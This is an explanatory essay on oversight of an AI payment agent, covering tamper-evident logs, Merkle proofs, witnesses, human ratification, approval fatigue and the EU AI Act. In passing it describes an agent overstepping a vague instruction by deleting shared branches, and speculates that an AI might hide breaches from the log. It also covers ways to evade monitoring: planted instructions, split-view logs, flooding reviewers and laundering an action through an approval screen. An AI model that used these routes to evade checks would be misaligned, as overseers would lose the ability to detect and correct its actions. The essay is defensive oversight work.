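A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. In a hash chain, each new hash covers both the new entry and the previous hash:

Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

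Here Xᵢ is entry *i*, Cᵢ is its hash in the chain, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The first entry has no previous hash, so the chain starts from an empty value.

Suppose a faulty verifier allowed two unsigned payments of $6,000 to the same new account. Someone later changes the second to $4,000, which would bring the day's total to exactly $10,000. The hashes in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

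| Entry | Original content | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, $6,000 to account A | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:00, $6,000 to account A | 92ab | 41f0 |
| 3 | 11:00, $3,000 to account B | e05d | b88c |

If the editor changes only the amount, anyone who recomputes the chain will get 41f0 for entry 2, where the log still has 92ab. If the editor also replaces 92ab with 41f0, entry 3's hash no longer matches, because it was computed from 92ab. To make the chain consistent again, the editor has to recompute every hash to the end of the log, which changes the last one from e05d to b88c. Anyone who kept a copy of e05d can then detect the edit.

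A checker also needs to know how long the log was, because if entry 3 is removed, the first two entries still form a valid chain that ends in 92ab.

### Merkle trees

A hash chain is slow to check because the keeper has to supply the data for every later entry to prove that one entry belongs to the log. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, calculated that such a proof could take 800 MB for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million. Their prototype used a tree of hashes and needed about 3 KB.

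A tree of this kind is called a Merkle tree. The keeper hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example with seven entries:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries 1 to 7 | a, b, c, d, e, f, j |
| Pairs | g = H(a ‖ b), h = H(c ‖ d), i = H(e ‖ f) |
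| Groups | k = H(g ‖ h), l = H(i ‖ j) |
| Root | H(k ‖ l) |

(The actual specification adds a different byte before hashing an entry and before hashing a pair, so that nobody can pass one off as the other.)

An inclusion proof shows that an entry belongs to the log with a given root. For entry 4, the keeper supplies the entry and the hashes c, g and l. The checker hashes the entry to get d, combines c and d to get h, combines g and h to get k, and combines k and l to get the root. If the result matches the root the checker already had, entry 4 is in the log.

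Each step covers about twice as many entries as the one before, so a proof for a log of *n* entries needs at most log₂ *n* hashes, rounded up. For a million entries that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. In a PunkGo log of 10,000 entries, Zhang measured proofs of 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. Producing one took about 19 milliseconds because the prototype first loaded every hash in the log, and a test with 100,000 entries was impractical. A better implementation could avoid loading them all.

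A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown since an earlier date. Suppose a checker stored the root, k, when the log had four entries. The log now has seven entries, and the keeper supplies a single hash, l. If H(k ‖ l) equals the new root, the first four entries are unchanged.

Most lengths don't fit the tree so neatly. To go from three entries to seven, the keeper has to supply c, d, g and l. The checker rebuilds the old root from g and c, then the new one from all four. For a million entries, such a proof has at most 21 hashes.

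Crosby and Wallach also let each point in the tree hold a summary of the entries below it, such as the largest payment. An auditor can then ask for every payment above $10,000, and the keeper can leave out any branch whose largest payment is smaller. The hashes cover the summaries, so the auditor can check that the keeper left out nothing relevant. For the company's rule, the auditor would also need to add up smaller payments to the same account.

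### A keeper who rewrites the whole log

Neither structure stops a keeper who controls the entire log from rewriting it. The keeper can change entry 2, recompute the hashes that depend on it and present b88c as the latest hash. The new log is consistent. Signing it doesn't help if the keeper also holds the signing key.

Zhang acknowledges that a person with full administrative rights could stop the PunkGo kernel, edit the stored entries and rebuild the tree. In one test, Zhang altered the third of five entries directly in storage, and an inclusion proof then failed against the original root. Zhang could detect the change because the original root was still available for comparison.

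Nian and colleagues rank log integrity on a four-level scale: unprotected, append-only, hash-chained and signed. The scale is useful for comparing products, but it doesn't account for who holds the signing key. An operator that signs its own log could reach the top level and still rewrite the log.

Schneier and Kelsey designed a defence for a different case, where a machine can be trusted until an attacker takes it over. The machine starts with a secret key shared with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each entry, it uses the current key to compute an authentication code that covers the whole log so far. It then hashes the key to produce the next one and destroys the old key.

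An attacker who captures the machine after entry 500 finds only key 501. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so the attacker can't recover key 500 or forge replacements for earlier entries. The attacker can still delete entries, but the trusted machine will detect the gap when it next receives the log. The attacker can also write any new entries from the moment of capture, and no log can prevent that.

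This design suits a company that worries about the agent breaking into the executor. It does little to reassure a customer who distrusts the company, because the company controlled the machine from the first entry. Crosby and Wallach address that case by assuming the log's keeper may be dishonest from the start and requiring it to prove its good behaviour repeatedly to outsiders.

### Witnesses

A witness is a party, independent of the keeper, that stores the log's length and latest root hash. When the log grows, the keeper sends the witness the new length, the new root and a consistency proof. The witness checks the proof against the root it already has and, if the proof is valid, signs and stores the new root. If a witness had stored the root of the original payment log, the keeper could not produce a valid proof leading from that root to the edited version. The witness needs only a few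 hashes for each check, so the company never has to disclose its payments.

Schneier and Kelsey described an early version of this idea, in which several machines write their latest hashes into one another's logs. An attacker who rewrites one log then also has to deal with the copies of its hashes in the others.

The keeper can still rewrite any entry added since the last exchange with the witness. If the company contacts the witness only at midnight, someone can alter the record of the 10:00 payment undetected at any time in the next 14 hours. More frequent contact shortens this period but makes the company depend more on the connection.

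A dishonest keeper can also maintain two versions of the log and show one to the witness and the other to an auditor. This is called a split view. The auditor can defeat it by accepting only roots that the witness has signed, unless the witness is dishonest too.

Using several witnesses reduces that risk, but the auditor has to decide how many signatures to require. Suppose there are *n* witnesses, at most *f* of them are dishonest, and the auditor requires *k* signatures. An honest witness signs at most one of two conflicting versions, while a dishonest one may sign both. The two versions can therefore collect at most (*n* − *f*) + 2*f* = *n* + *f* signatures between them. They need 2*k* to deceive two auditors, so the keeper must fail if

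2*k* > *n* + *f*

If one of five witnesses is dishonest, the auditor needs four signatures. If three were enough, the keeper could split the four honest witnesses into two pairs, show each pair a different version of the log, and have the dishonest witness sign both. Requiring four means that the auditor cannot accept new roots while two witnesses are offline.

All these methods need somebody to do the checking. Crosby and Wallach assume at least one incorruptible auditor and stress that a keeper can tamper freely with any part of the log it knows nobody will audit. They suggest checking a random sample of the published roots. If an auditor checks each root with a probability of 1%, a keeper who falsifies 300 roots has about a 5% chance of escaping detection, but one who falsifies a single root has a 99% chance. Light sampling therefore gives very little protection against a single large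 fraud.

### Missing and false entries

Certificate Transparency shows the difference between integrity and completeness because its designers had to deal with both. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate issued by a certificate authority. If an authority makes a mistake or is compromised by an attacker, it could issue a certificate for the bank's address to an impostor. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) specified public logs of certificates, so that a bank could look for any that it never requested.

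The logs don't prevent an authority from issuing a bad certificate, and hashes can't reveal a certificate that nobody submitted. In the later version of the specification, Laurie and colleagues therefore intend browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, so an authority has to log its certificates if it wants them to work. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp. If it later fails to include the certificate, anyone with the timestamp can show that the log misbehaved.

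The company could apply the same idea if its bank refused every payment order without a receipt from the log, but a bank is unlikely to arrange this for one customer. The company gets much the same result if only the executor has a credential and the executor records every order. It can check this by comparing the log with the bank's statement each day. A payment that is on the statement but not in the log means somebody has found another route to the bank. Entry numbers would not reveal this, because an unlogged payment leaves no gap in the sequence.

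By design, PunkGo's log omits actions that the kernel refuses because the agent lacks permission. In a test with 20 attempted actions, the log contained the 15 allowed ones and none of the five forbidden ones. In the sequence of steps that Zhang describes, the kernel refuses a forbidden action before it deducts anything from the agent's budget. This contradicts Zhang's argument that agents can't keep probing for weaknesses because every attempt uses up part of a limited budget. The company should record refusals, since 40 refused payments in an hour would be an early sign that someone had taken over the agent.

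An entry can also lack a detail the rule depends on. Nian and colleagues say that checking a rule against a log can have three outcomes: the system complied, it broke the rule, or nobody can tell. If the payment log doesn't record signatures, an auditor who finds $12,000 sent to one new account can't tell whether the named employee approved it. Adding more entries of the same kind would not help. The company should therefore use its rules to decide what to record.

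A false entry can have a valid hash. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), a mailing-list post, reproduces an email in which Kelsey says that cryptographic audit logs work only "if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". A machine that meets this condition can still record false information. If a fraudster's invoice carries a real supplier's name, and the executor copies that name into the log, the hashes will preserve the mistake.

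### The cost of keeping records

Good records take little time to make. Nian and colleagues ran 1,000 tool calls through Aegis and measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, with 99% of calls delayed by 23.1 milliseconds or less. Writing the record isn't listed among the steps included in the 8.3 milliseconds, so the full delay may be longer. Zhang's measurements suggest the difference is small, since PunkGo took 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds to check and record a typical action. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

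Nian and colleagues found that only two of the approaches they surveyed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. They also tested how much an investigator could recover without a log. Their method adds a faint statistical pattern to each agent's words, with a different pattern for each agent. In groups of four to six agents, it assigned between 82% and 87% of the text to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, accuracy at identifying agents fell to between 22% and 24%, compared with at most about 4% for other methods.

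This could help a company find out which of several agents wrote a misleading email. It would help little with the payment limit, because the pattern is in the text, not in the bank transfer. Nian and colleagues accept that such recovery can't check whether a system followed a rule or repair a record that someone has altered. They built all the tools they tested, and the damaged texts did not come from an attacker trying to defeat the method.

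### Detection, reversal and sanction

A log can't prevent a breach, but it can help enforce a rule if breaches have consequences. A breach must first be detected, which a program separate from the verifier could do by applying the payment rule to each new entry and alerting somebody when an account's total passes $10,000 without a signature.

Fast detection makes damage easier to reverse or at least limit. The most money that can leave the company before an alert is the agent's maximum payment rate multiplied by the detection delay. If the bank limits the agent to $20,000 an hour, up to $5,000 can leave between checks made every 15 minutes, and up to $480,000 between daily checks. After an alert, the company can ask the bank to try to recall the money.

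Sanction works differently, because it is supposed to influence people before they act. Schneier and Kelsey observe that many security systems do not directly prevent fraud. They detect it, provide evidence for a court and rely on the law to deter the next attempt. A person who weighs the odds will refrain if

*p* × *S* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of being caught, *S* is the cost of the penalty and *G* is the gain. An employee who could steal $50,000 with an even chance of being caught would need to fear a penalty worth more than $100,000.

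This reasoning is hard to apply to an AI system. An agent that misreads an invoice isn't weighing the consequences. Nor is an agent that follows a planted instruction, although the fraudster who wrote it may be, and the log could help the police find them. By the time somebody reads the log, the session in which the agent made the payment is probably over. The operator can revoke the agent's credentials and a developer can retrain the model, but these measures change what the agent can do or tends to do, and would work equally well if the agent had never expected them.

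The log might deter a system whose aims conflict with its operator's. If the system expected a recorded breach to lead to retraining that would obstruct its aims, it might avoid the breach, or it might commit the breach and try harder to hide it. Schneier and Kelsey had human offenders in mind, so their argument doesn't show which response is more likely, and an operator shouldn't count on deterrence.

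PunkGo gives each agent a budget and imposes something like a fine. When a person rejects an action that the kernel has held for approval, the kernel deducts 20% of the amount the action would have used from the agent's budget. Zhang presents this as a deterrent, but it works more reliably as a limit, because even an agent that the deductions don't deter will run out of budget.

The operator is easier to deter, because a company can lose customers, pay damages or face a fine, and its managers know this when they decide how much freedom to give an agent. But a record deters the company only if it can't rewrite the record unnoticed after an accident, so at least one witness has to be outside its control.

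### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

Logging will also become a legal duty for some AI systems. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks, monitor the system after it reaches the market and oversee its operation. According to Zhang, Article 19 requires keeping the logs for at least six months.

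Zhang says these duties become enforceable on 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in areas that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. An agent that only pays suppliers' invoices probably falls into neither group, so the company would be keeping its log by choice.

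Article 12 concerns whether a system can record the relevant events. It does not mention hash chains or witnesses, and a provider could meet its wording with a log that an administrator can edit. Zhang adds that the article seems to assume a provider who runs a central log, which is a problem when people run agents on their own computers. The same person may then be the provider, the user and the keeper of the log, with nobody else able to notice a change.

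## Human ratification

A log shows a bad payment only after the money has gone, and a verifier stops only the payments its rule describes. The company's rule also calls for human judgement, requiring a named employee to sign any payment that would bring an account's total above $10,000. The signature is a much weaker safeguard if the employee doesn't understand the payment, or if the money can be sent without a signature.

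### Ratification and its neighbours

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for arrangements that give a person very different amounts of control. Suppose the agent proposes a $12,000 payment to a new account while the employee is at lunch.

- If the company only keeps the employee informed, the money leaves and an email about it waits in the inbox.
- If the employee can intervene, the payment appears on a screen with a stop button and goes out ten minutes later, because nobody pressed the button.
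- If the employee reviews payments afterwards, this one appears in the log that they read on Friday.
- If the payment needs ratification, it is still waiting when the employee gets back.

Ratification is the only arrangement that blocks an action when no human responds. This makes it the strongest arrangement for payments, where an hour's delay rarely matters. It would be a poor choice for an agent that shuts down overheating machines, where the power to intervene is more useful than approval in advance.

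*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what a system does. This definition is so broad that a company that promises "human oversight" of its payments may be promising only that somebody can watch them.

### The conditions of ratification

An approval counts as ratification if it meets four conditions:

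- The action has no effect without the approval.
- The approval comes through a channel that the governed system cannot use.
- The approval covers one exact action and expires.
- The person understands the consequence and can refuse.

The payment system meets the first condition if the executor holds the only bank credential and rejects any unsigned order over the limit.

If the employee approves payments by replying to an email, and the agent can send email from the employee's account, the agent can approve its own payments. The employee should sign on a separate device, with a key that never enters the agent's computer. The device should show text taken from the payment order, not the agent's description of it, because the agent could persuade the employee to approve a payment they should refuse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar precaution. The reviewing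 model never sees the agent's own messages, because the agent might write persuasive excuses for a dangerous command.

An approval also has to match what the executor does. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) designed an approval screen that shows the tool, file and recipient as a trusted monitor recorded them. The system checks again if any of these change after the review. Approvals should also expire, because circumstances can change before they are used. If the employee signs on Monday and the supplier reports a hijacked email account on Wednesday, Monday's unused approval should no longer work.

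An employee can't really refuse if every late payment brings a reprimand, or if the request comes from a manager they dare not contradict. Refusing one order may also not be enough. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that approval systems distinguish between rejecting a single action and rejecting a whole approach, so that an agent doesn't try the same thing another way.

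Ratification makes an employee part of the trusted base, so the guarantee is limited by that person's judgement when they ratify. An engineer can inspect the credential, the signing device and the expiry date, but the company can only assess the employee's understanding by measuring it.

### A vague prompt, a blanket permission and a batch of 200

Suppose a manager tells the payment agent to "settle what we owe the new suppliers", and the agent proposes sending $50,000 to one of them. The manager had not seen this account or this amount, so the instruction doesn't ratify the payment. Anthropic gives a similar example, based on its own incident log, in which a user asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.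 The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Software built to check for consent makes this mistake too. Anthropic tested its reviewing model on 52 real actions that went beyond an agent's instructions, and the model let 17% through. In most of the misses that the company examined, the model identified the danger but treated an earlier remark or approval as consent for the new action.

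A blanket permission, such as "always allow payments to this supplier", fails because the employee can't know which payments will follow. The company should handle it as a rule change, because that is what it is. A narrower permission can work well if the company writes it as a limit that the verifier enforces, such as $3,000 a month to the electricity company.

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code had created at least one standing permission for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these permissions let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which lets it run almost anything. A single approval can also be broad. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises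 whatever code the script contains.

Batch approval is harder to judge. Suppose the agent presents 200 payments that need a signature, with one button to approve them all. If the signature covers a hash of the whole list, the approval applies to exactly those payments, and nobody can add or change one afterwards. But an employee who spends five minutes on the list has 1.5 seconds for each payment, which is too little time to understand each one.

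The employee could understand the batch if it had a simple structure. Suppose trusted software reports that 197 payments match signed purchase orders to the cent, and lists the other three separately. The employee can then examine those three closely and rely on the software for the rest. This arrangement is reasonable, but the protection for those 197 payments comes from the software.

### Approving without looking

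Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. A high approval rate alone is little evidence of how well users review requests. Users would approve 97% if 3% of requests were bad and they refused exactly those, but they could also approve 97% by clicking "approve" without reading and occasionally refusing at random. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which requests were bad.

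Anthropic ran a coding study in a test environment with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research firm. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but not which behaviour. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of the commands planted early in a session and about 5% of those planted after 50 or more prompts.

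Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It missed only six that a tester caught, so the two together would have blocked 943. The company published these results to justify making automatic review the default in its product. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose and lacked the project knowledge that gives a human reviewer an advantage. People may do better at work, but they would have to do much better before a company could treat a signature as proof that somebody had checked.

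Mitchell and colleagues describe two tendencies that could explain such results. In approval fatigue, people stop paying close attention after many similar requests. In automation bias, people accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, which can happen on the first request. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue, but the testers missed about five commands in six even early in a session, so fewer prompts alone would not have solved the problem.

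Long use of automation can make reviewers worse at their job. Mitchell and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get for when they have to step in. An employee who no longer processes invoices by hand may gradually forget what a normal invoice looks like.

Software practitioners describe their habits more favourably than the results with planted commands suggest. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. More than three-quarters said they check a request more closely when it involves writing, deleting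 or gaining extra privileges.

These are self-reports from volunteers, and people tend to overstate their own diligence. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

Many users eventually turn off approval prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic found new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. The share passes 40% by a user's 750th session, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. Some of these users may have good reason to trust the agent, but they aren't ratifying its actions in those sessions.

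Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern in 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. These included 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no known damage yet. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of these, the user had already removed the approval step by having actions approved automatically. In 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information. Some reports fall in both groups. Public reports can't be used to measure how often review fails, because people rarely report the deletions they prevented.

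### Missing what matters

A careful reviewer can still miss the consequence of a request if the screen doesn't show it. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, and the request breaks the user's rule only because the agent copied the raw rows into the file several steps earlier.

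The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
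| The details, the user's original rule and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The benefit of arranging those facts around the consequence is less certain. Hossain and colleagues estimate that, after adjustment, this arrangement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but their 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

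Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The rate could well be higher in actual workplaces, where far fewer than half of all requests are unsafe and reviewers have less reason to be suspicious. The screen also depends on the monitor that traces the agent's earlier steps. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it misses one, the screen omits the important fact and looks reassuring to the reviewer.

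A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that works through a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the agent to carry out tasks and could inspect its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, in six attempts, was that the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the correct answer.

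The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The three displays came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

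For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the checklist and compared it with a version of the original. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. But when they mistook a wrong answer for a right one, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. The estimates are imprecise, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked people to judge finished answers, not actions awaiting approval. The results still give a company reason to test a new approval screen by counting the errors people catch, because users may like a screen that doesn't help them.

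Reviewers may also understand an action perfectly well and disagree about whether it is too risky. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had three reviewers classify 125 coding actions as safe, in need of approval or forbidden. Their agreement, measured by a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52. Kappa compares the observed agreement, P₀, with the agreement that chance would produce, Pₑ:

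κ = (P₀ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance alone would make two reviewers agree 40% of the time, a kappa of 0.52 would mean they agreed about 71% of the time.

However, Turan used a language model in place of human reviewers, and told it to act as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. The pragmatic one rated 87 actions safe and the cautious one only 45. This shows how much a reviewer's attitude to risk can change the verdict, but it doesn't measure how much real reviewers disagree. The payment rule avoids some of this problem by fixing in advance which payments need a signature, though the employee still has to decide which of them are acceptable.

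### Five requests or five hundred

Turan compares two checks on the same agent, one that sends a reviewer five requests a day and one that sends 500. If each request takes 30 seconds to review, five take two and a half minutes and 500 take four hours and ten minutes, more than half of an eight-hour day. Spread evenly over that day, the 500 requests would arrive about every 58 seconds.

Thirty seconds is a fair guess for a simple decision, since median times in the study by Hossain and colleagues ranged from 16 to 39 seconds. At 16.3 seconds each, the reviewer would finish 500 requests in two hours and 16 minutes, but people who worked at that pace were using the short description and approved more than half of the unsafe requests. At 33.2 seconds each, the pace with the best screen, 500 requests would take about four hours and 37 minutes. Harder cases take much longer. Participants in the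 third Magentic-UI study needed about 220 seconds on average to check an answer with the new interface, so 500 checks would take more than 30 hours.

Turan also models the effect of fatigue. In the model, a reviewer catches everything up to a capacity of C requests and then gets steadily worse. The chance of catching a dangerous request at position ℓ in the day is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

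With a capacity of 50, the chance of catching a dangerous request is 80% at the 60th request and falls to its minimum of 20% at the 90th. A dangerous request at a random point among 500 would have about a 31% chance of being caught, while one among five would always be caught.

Five is still not necessarily safer, because the reviewer can't catch a dangerous action that the check never sends. Turan simulated this trade-off with the 125 actions. For a reviewer with a capacity of 50, the best policy sent 72% of the actions to the reviewer, and 22% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 39% when the policy sent everything.

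Turan chose the curve's shape rather than fitting it to data on people, so these figures only illustrate how extra review could reduce safety. The model probably overestimates how well fresh reviewers perform, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the start.

An attacker can exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one bad request among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, the reviewer had a capacity of 25. One policy escalated 88% of routine actions and another escalated 26%. When the attacker added 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against the first policy and never against the second. A fraudster could try this by sending the company dozens of small invoices before a large false one.

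Because no payment goes out without the employee's approval, the company can limit how many requests the employee handles in a day and hold the rest until the next day. Some honest suppliers will be paid late, but nobody can get a payment through unread by flooding the employee with requests.

### Whether a signature only moves the blame

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight often make matters worse. People mostly can't provide the oversight the rules require, yet the rules make a faulty system look acceptable and let the agencies and vendors behind it shift responsibility to the person overseeing it.

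The objection applies to the payment example. Suppose the employee approves 500 payments in a day from a screen that shows only a short description of each, and one of them sends $50,000 to a fraudster. The log holds the employee's valid signature, so the company can say a person approved the payment. But the company chose the screen and the number of requests, and the evidence suggests that most people in the employee's position would have signed too.

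The objection is correct for approvals of this kind, but it is weaker for ratification that meets all four conditions. A company can take several steps to meet them.

One way to improve human review is to ask for fewer and weightier decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger, but the difference suggests that people engage more when a decision matters to them. The verifier chooses which payments need the employee's approval, and the employee can then spend ten minutes on each of five requests in under an hour.

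The company can also show the employee what a payment would do. For files, a system can make the changes in a protected copy and show the results. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back all of an agent's changes until the user commits them, which the agent cannot do itself. The user reviews the files the agent actually added, changed or deleted, instead of guessing what a command will do. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and the user could still reject the changes in the other three. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. A bank transfer has no protected copy, so the payment screen has to show the consequence in advance, for example that the account's bank details changed yesterday.

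The company can also use the fake invoices that test its verifier to find out whether the employee is really checking, provided that the executor never pays them. If the employee catches all of 60 test cases, the company can be 95% confident that the true miss rate for such cases is below about 5%. Sixty tests would take more than a year at one a week, or about three months at one per working day. At the faster rate, a sixth of the employee's requests would be fake if there were five real ones a day. The tests must also resemble real fraud, or the employee will learn to spot the tests.

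Requiring two people to sign helps if they make different mistakes. With the best screen in the table, a reviewer approved 24.2% of unsafe requests. Two such reviewers would both approve about 6% of them if their errors were independent, but still 24.2% if they always missed the same ones. Two people who see the same screen will probably share some errors, and each may relax because the other is also checking. Requiring both to approve would also block more harmless requests from honest suppliers. If their refusals are independent, about 74% of harmless requests would pass, compared with 85.8% for one reviewer.

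Two inattentive reviewers are not much better than one. If each misses 86.4% of bad requests, as Anthropic's testers did, about 75% will get past both of them, even if their errors are independent.

These measures don't settle who should take the blame, but records can help. The company's log should store what the employee saw, how long the screen was open and how many requests the employee had already handled that day. An investigator could then tell whether the employee was careless or the job was impossible. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to banks in a draft framework in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. At one of the framework's levels of autonomy, a person must approve every material action and see the specific resource it would affect. A bank cannot claim to operate at that level if its approval logs show that people accept actions reflexively.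 This puts the burden on the bank, much as Green proposes that agencies should have to show that human oversight works before they rely on it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. In Mitchell and colleagues' summary, the people overseeing a system must be able to monitor it for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to intervene. The Act mentions a stop button as one way to interrupt a system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

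Most of these duties concern the ability to intervene. A system that acts without prior approval but has a stop button might comply. Article 14 comes closest to requiring ratification in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

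Like the logging duties in Article 12, Article 14 has been postponed to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Mitchell and colleagues complain that governance frameworks specify what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision. Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors that reviewers must catch. A provider might therefore add a stop button and a warning about automation bias without testing whether they help. But the article does require that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could use that word to ask for the results of planted tests.

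## Combining verifier, log and ratification in one rule

An employee who catches most bad payments still can't stop one made through a forgotten bank login, because nobody asks the employee to sign it. The table shows what each mechanism would do on its own. With ratification alone, the employee has to sign every payment.

| What goes wrong | Verifier alone | Log alone | Ratification alone |
|---|---|---|---|
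| The agent orders $12,000 for a new account without a signature | Stops it | Exposes it | Stops it until the employee signs |
| A fraudster's $9,000 invoice looks genuine | Lets it through | Keeps evidence for investigators | Stops it if the employee notices |
| The list of known accounts is wrong | Applies the rule to the wrong facts | Exposes the error if someone compares the bank's records | Stops the payment if the employee notices |
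| Somebody pays through a spare bank login | Misses it | Exposes it if someone compares the bank statement | Misses it |
| An administrator rewrites the records | Misses it | Exposes it if there is a witness | Misses it |

### From proposal to settlement

Suppose the agent has a $12,000 invoice from a supplier that the company has never paid. With all three mechanisms in place, the payment goes through six steps:

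1. The agent sends the verifier the account, the amount and the invoice number.
2. The verifier finds that the account is new and that its total for the day would rise from zero to $12,000. It matches the invoice to a purchase order, then asks the named employee for a signature because the total is above $10,000.
3. The employee sees the exact order on a separate device and signs it. The verifier checks the signature and issues an approval with a unique number.
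4. The executor writes the order to the log, with the approval, the signature, the facts that the verifier used and the version of the rule. It waits for the log to confirm that the entry is stored.
5. The executor sends the order to the bank.
6. The bank replies with a transaction number, which the executor adds to the log as a new entry. That night a separate program compares the log with the bank statement, and a witness stores the latest hash.

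The system decides in steps 2 and 3, records in step 4 and acts in step 5. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *AI Space Physics*, make this order a condition for calling an AI institution "strongly governable". They use "institution" to mean a long-running AI system that uses tools and can extend its own powers. They argue that if an effect can come before its record, the record is only retrospective logging.

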